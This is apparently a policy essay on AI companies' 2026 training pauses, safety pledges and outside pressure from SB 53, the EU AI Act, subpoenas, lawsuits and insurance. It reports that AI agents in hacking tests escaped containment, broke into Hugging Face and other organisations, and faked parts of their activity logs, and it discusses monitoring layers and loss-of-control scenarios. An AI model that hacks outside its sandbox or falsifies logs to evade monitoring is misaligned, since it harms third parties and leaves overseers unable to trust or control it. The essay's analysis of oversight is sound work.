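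The two sides mostly disagree about what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge. If it would have used the exception anyway, the public lost little and gained some useful reports, but if there was even a modest chance that it would have paused, the loss could be large. The defence also implies that the company with the most prominent pledge to pause couldn't realistically keep it unless its rivals did the same, which is very close to what the companies' critics have been saying.

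### What other companies promise if a rival cuts corners

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, says more vaguely that the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

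These clauses make some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar model prevents little harm. Under Hand's rule, the precaution then justifies less of a burden because it reduces the probability of harm by less.

The same reasoning works badly for AI systems that might escape control. Suppose one company releases a system with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a second company releases another with the same independent risk. The second release raises the total chance of disaster from 5 percent to 9.75 percent (1 − 0.95²), so stopping it is almost as valuable as it would have been without the first release.

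Under clauses like these, one company's unsafe release could also allow several others to relax their rules at once. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### Would a company stop if it couldn't show that its AI was safe?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that if AI surpassing top human experts arrived within four years, the chance that any company would succeed in making a high-assurance safety case was under 20 percent. This is a detailed argument, open to checking, that a system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He also expected that companies without such a case would carry on unless something forced them to stop.

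He didn't think this was always the wrong choice, because a more careful company that stops may simply leave the field to less careful ones. One of the commenters on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives some illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if the careful company develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

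1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 60 = 67 percent.

If it stops, the chance falls to 60 percent. Stopping would be worthwhile only if it improved the rivals' chances by about 7 percentage points, perhaps by persuading governments to slow everyone down. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but the 80 percent is the company's estimate of its own safety. If the company is no safer than its rivals, stopping would not lower the chance, and any improvement it prompted in the rivals' chances would be a gain.

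So far, events fit Greenblatt's forecast fairly well. Anthropic kept developing AI after METR criticised its risk report. Its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That is much weaker than its 2023 promise, which required a pause if the company's own safeguards weren't ready. But Greenblatt's forecast was about stopping, and companies can slow down without stopping.

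### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July, Sam Altman had said the breach forced the company to pause training. According to 界面's *奥特曼称OpenAI正推进Astra开放，但因网络安全风险需延后部署* (2026), he said on August 7 that its next model, Astra, needed a little more time before release because it was so good at hacking.

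OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives two reasons, the break-in and tests suggesting that Astra's hacking ability might be "critical".

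This is the closest any of the delays came to following a company's own rules. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at its highest risk level, "Critical", during development as well as before release. But the break-in had already shown that OpenAI's test environments were unsafe, so we can't tell whether the rule alone would have slowed the company down.

Despite the August repairs, agents again escaped a secure test environment on the weekend of September 19, and OpenAI paused training a second time, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). In July, by contrast, it had restarted its hacking tests within two days.

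Later in September OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) adds that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Unlike before the break-in, the company listened to its worried staff and accepted a delay. It may have learned from the accident, or it may have feared that another one so soon after the first would damage its reputation.

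### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic announced its first pause after the fact, saying at the end of August that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of what its models had done in hacking tests. The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety measures (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

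On September 12 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build better AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

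Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the speed of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Altman and other rivals publicly backed Amodei by that night, although Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

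The call drew suspicion as well as support. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In June, Anthropic had suggested an international mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

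On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a more expensive step, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety projects.

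### How much time does six weeks buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could erase half of it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research, so its staff can keep looking for better methods to use in the next model. Rivals are also free to continue, which limits the effect of one company's restraint.

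Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable AI during the first 14 days after training it. If it kept this up as AI took over more of the research, Lifland expects that the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that could fully automate AI research, and about four weeks for AI that could do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

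Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This is far shorter than the extra year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver needs to stop, while Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

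All of these estimates measure how long a delay postpones a danger, but a delay can also help in other ways. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent thieves from copying its next model, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives only slightly later. Nobody can judge the benefit yet, because it depends on what the company's staff achieve by January.

### Restraint, scandal or fear of regulation?

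The summer pauses were mainly reactions to accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after their models attacked real systems, and both gave the attacks as the reason. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote that next time companies should slow down before "any absurd loss of control events" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than case-by-case decisions.

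A pause after an accident can still be a responsible choice. Anthropic paused for several weeks before telling the public, which suggests that good publicity wasn't its only aim. But these pauses don't show that either company would have paused if its agents had misbehaved without breaking into anyone's systems.

The slowdowns also carried less competitive risk than a pause in an ordinary month. The two leading rivals slowed down at around the same time, so neither gave the other several weeks to get ahead. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. That may have given each company some confidence that the other would be cautious too.

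Fear of regulation is harder to detect. A company that expected strict new rules might slow down to show that it didn't need them. But the employees' letter asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI down, and Amodei proposed a law in the essay announcing Anthropic's November delay. Anthropic could still be acting partly out of self-interest, since a law that slowed everyone would protect it from being overtaken while it waited, but a sincerely careful company would want the same protection.

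Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence of self-restraint, because no accident immediately preceded it and the company's rules no longer required it. It came only 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when executives might have been especially anxious to please investors. Investors didn't seem to mind, as the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A few hours of trading is too little to judge the delay's eventual cost, and investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's announcement. But if investors do reward caution, managers have less to fear from them than Stein's model of short-sighted companies suggests.

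The delay may also have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic might be able to check, if their access covers its training schedule and they are free to publish what they find.

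## What outside pressure do AI companies face, and has it changed what they do?

Evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company invited them, and it could ask them to leave. Governments can make demands that a company isn't free to refuse, and in 2026 several began making such demands of frontier AI companies.

| Pressure | What it requires | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
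| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report the gravest incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
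| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Nobody | None |
| Lawsuits | Pay for harm, or stop causing it | Courts | Whatever the company can pay |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million. Suppose obeying a rule would cost that company $5 million in delays. If it weighed only that cost against the fine, it would break California's rule once even if it were certain to be fined, but it would obey the European rule if it saw more than a 1-in-300 chance of the maximum fine.

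### California's law and the Hugging Face break-in

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. The law firm O'Melveny notes that these developers must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

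The law lets companies choose their own precautions. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the reporting rule didn't apply. A senior official from the emergency office told a state hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same conclusion in July. The law lists four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these are true:

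- The model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
- The incident showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third was the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the first condition easier to establish but doesn't settle the third. The rule also has the order wrong, because officials need a report to work out whether a model was deceptive and how dangerous it was, but a company has to report only if the deception and danger already meet the rule's conditions.

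The RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so they have the same gap.

The public might learn little even from a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report needs little more than a date and a short summary. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish a summary that doesn't identify the models involved, according to Johnson (2025) at CalMatters. Workplace safety improved when press releases named the employers at fault, and an anonymous summary can't put the same pressure on a company.

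### Did SB 53 change practice or paperwork?

AI companies had safety frameworks well before SB 53, starting with Anthropic's in 2023. The law therefore can't have created them, though it may help keep them in place.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) praises the state laws for holding developers to their safety commitments, but the prospect of a fine for breaking a commitment can also give companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the law influenced the decision. The same revision introduced regular Risk Reports that cover some internal models, which the state had just begun to require information about. If the law contributed to both changes, it led to more disclosure but also to a weaker commitment.

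There is less evidence that precautions have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their poorly monitored hacking tests during the first seven months of California's law, SB 53. Both fixed their monitoring soon after discovering the break-ins, which the law hadn't required them to report. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

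Supporters of the law would judge it differently. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to gather evidence for later rules while officials still know too little to write detailed ones. By that standard, a visible gap in the first year is useful if legislators close it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it hears about serious incidents and to get better at checking what companies tell it. Of the people who wrote or advised on the report, one has since moved to the emergency office, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law.

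In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor with full access might well have asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring its hacking tests. But a yearly audit could have missed the problem, especially if the auditor concentrated on models that were about to go on sale.

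### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act goes further than SB 53 because developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, as well as describe what they do. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines.

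The clearest response to the Act so far has been companies signing a voluntary code, which the Commission published to help them comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in the summer of 2025, shortly before the duties began. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The signatures show that a deadline can get companies to make commitments, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before they ran the tests that went wrong.

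The Commission's first use of its new powers may concern those tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was assessing replies from the two companies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. The investigations would cover break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations.

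*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the hacking tests. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on sale, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the largest fine any AI company faces wouldn't apply to the work that caused the accidents. The exemption may protect OpenAI less for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released that model to the public two days before the break-in began.

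It is too early to trace any change in precautions to the Commission's powers. OpenAI announced its new monitoring rules about three weeks after the powers took effect, but also about five weeks after it publicly admitted responsibility for the attack. By then American officials and reporters were asking questions too.

### Withdrawals and subpoenas in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but the government has other ways to influence AI companies. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* explains that officials are meant to use the 30 days to look for cybersecurity threats.

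That month the Commerce Department also used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The withdrawal lasted from June 12 to July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order says it does not create a licensing requirement.

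These are the clearest cases of a government changing what a frontier AI company did. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models, which probably made the next "voluntary" request harder for any company to refuse. But delaying a release helps safety mainly if someone uses the time to find and fix problems. The public can't tell whether that happened, because the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing arrangements, according to The Information. Companies also can't prepare the right precautions unless they know what officials are looking for.

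The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has also sought information. At the start of October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the agency's investigation as likely to escalate. Later that month the agency confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could change how it designs its models, but no such change has become public.

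Subpoenas could still provide important information that outside reviews can miss. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures. An investigator with a subpoena can ask for emails in which staff warned executives, and for records of what the executives did next.

### The White House Accord

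On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
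2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

This is a sensible list, and several of the steps would have helped OpenAI in July. The fourth would have provided a way to get a warning about unmonitored tests to the board without relying on the executives who wanted the tests finished quickly.

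But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also began without penalties, and its members cut pollution no faster than other companies. Unlike Responsible Care, which let companies grade themselves, the accord requires an outside auditor. It also has the advantage of far fewer members. With the 180 chemical companies in the earlier example, one that spends $1 million on safety breaks even once the industry gains $180 million. If six companies share the industry's reputation equally, that figure falls to $6 million, though each company still gets only a sixth of the benefit.

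Google DeepMind and Meta will be a fairly good test of the accord, because their safety frameworks lacked independent audits in mid-2026. If both hire auditors, the accord will probably be part of the reason. If they also publish the auditors' criticisms and fix the faults, it will have changed their safety practices as well as their paperwork.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a poorer test because Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had agreed, about two weeks before the signing, to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, welcomed this as meaningful progress but argued that oversight shouldn't depend on a company's consent. Carson, who runs an advocacy group, wants the law to guarantee auditors' access and make companies keep the records of their agents' behaviour.

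### What lawsuits can reach

A company can also be sued over conduct that no AI law covers. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

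California alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and that the company has stonewalled the state's investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, a court order could matter more than the fines, because a judge could require specific precautions and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

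Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to people who used ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General blames the harm on the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and wants Altman to be held personally liable. A fine on a company falls mostly on its shareholders, so personal liability might have more influence on an executive deciding whether to hurry.

Lawsuits and questions from regulators have changed at least one AI company's product. Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of users who were minors. In October 2025, about a year after the first suit, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats, citing news reports and regulators' questions. Companies usually respond best when, as in this case, the harm is already public and the victims are their own customers.

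### What a court award is worth

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December, the company said a buyer had bid a little over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval.

The bankruptcy, whatever caused it, limits what anyone can collect from the company. Suppose the sale were its only source of money, and $12 million went to lenders with a prior claim and to bankruptcy costs. If the company owed everyone else $200 million, they would get ten cents on the dollar. A family that had won $10 million in court would receive $1 million, unless an insurer or another defendant paid the rest.

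This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, which leaves victims unpaid and also weakens the incentive to take precautions. It can also affect companies that start out rich, because a company that could have paid damages when it skipped a precaution may have lost too much value to pay by the time a court rules.

### Could compulsory insurance help?

Governments could deal with this problem by requiring AI companies to buy insurance against the harm they might do. Insurers would then have a reason to check their customers' precautions and charge careless companies more.

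Take the earlier example of a $20 million step that cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and a company with $1 billion to lose. If premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, the step saves the company these amounts:

| Insurance | What the step saves the company |
|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check the step | $50 million |
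| Full cover, but the insurer can't check it | Nothing |
| $2 billion of cover, and the insurer can check the step | $15 million |

The company takes the step only in the second case. Insurance that doesn't depend on precautions is worse for safety than no insurance, because the company no longer fears losing its own money. A low limit on cover doesn't solve the problem either, since in this example the law would have to require more than $3 billion of cover to make the step worthwhile.

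Trout reviews how insurers have behaved in other industries. Some have inspected their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information from courts. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, because companies already have other reasons to prevent small accidents that hurt their own customers.

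Trout therefore proposes that the law require cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the AI companies own together. Each company would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful. American nuclear power companies already have a mutual insurer that works somewhat like this. Trout would bar a company from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since the company would just be promising to pay itself.

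Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without a law, so there is no change in AI companies' conduct to measure. Pricing would be difficult because insurers have no record of AI disasters comparable to the millions of past car crashes they use to estimate the risk of new ones. If the insurer estimated the chance of the accident at a tenth of its true value, both before and after the step, the step would reduce the premium by only $5 million and the company would skip it. Very large disasters would also bankrupt the insurer, and nobody could make a claim after one that killed everyone. A government could reduce these problems by using insurance alongside safety rules rather than in place of them.

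### Can rules do harm?

People who oppose detailed AI rules worry that legislators will choose the wrong precautions. The technology changes in months, while a law can take years to amend. For this reason, AEI considers mandatory disclosure a better start. SB 53 is the kind of flexible law these opponents prefer, but its definition of an incident was out of date within seven months. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting an agency adjust the details as people learn more, which would help with both problems.

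A badly designed rule can discourage a precaution. SB 53 requires companies to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use (quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), so a company that assesses less has less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such disclosure rules reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less thoroughly, unless the law also sets a minimum.

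Rules can favour large companies because some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. If those costs are $5 million a year, they are 1 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $50 billion. California largely avoids this by giving smaller developers lighter duties. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, and it has less money to lose if the model causes an accident.

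Strict rules could also push work to places they don't cover. Wiener himself notes that anyone can already download capable models, many of them built abroad. Also, if the law applies mainly when a company releases a model, the company can keep a more dangerous one for its own use, with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regular reports on internal models, which would also remove the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

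Governments don't always press for caution, either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House's terms on the day of the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Less than four months earlier, the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company deciding whether to delay a release could cite the government's actions that year to support either choice.

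AI companies and their investors also help decide how much pressure they face. A draft of Trump's June order would have given officials 90 days to review new models, but the final version gave them 30, after objections from industry figures including the investor David Sacks (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed (Winshell 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Late changes also narrowed the bill's protection for whistleblowers (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*), although insiders had been the first to notice the danger at OpenAI.

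In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By then it had disclosed the break-in and was preparing to monitor its tests, so stricter reporting rules would burden it less than before. The rules would also apply to its rivals.
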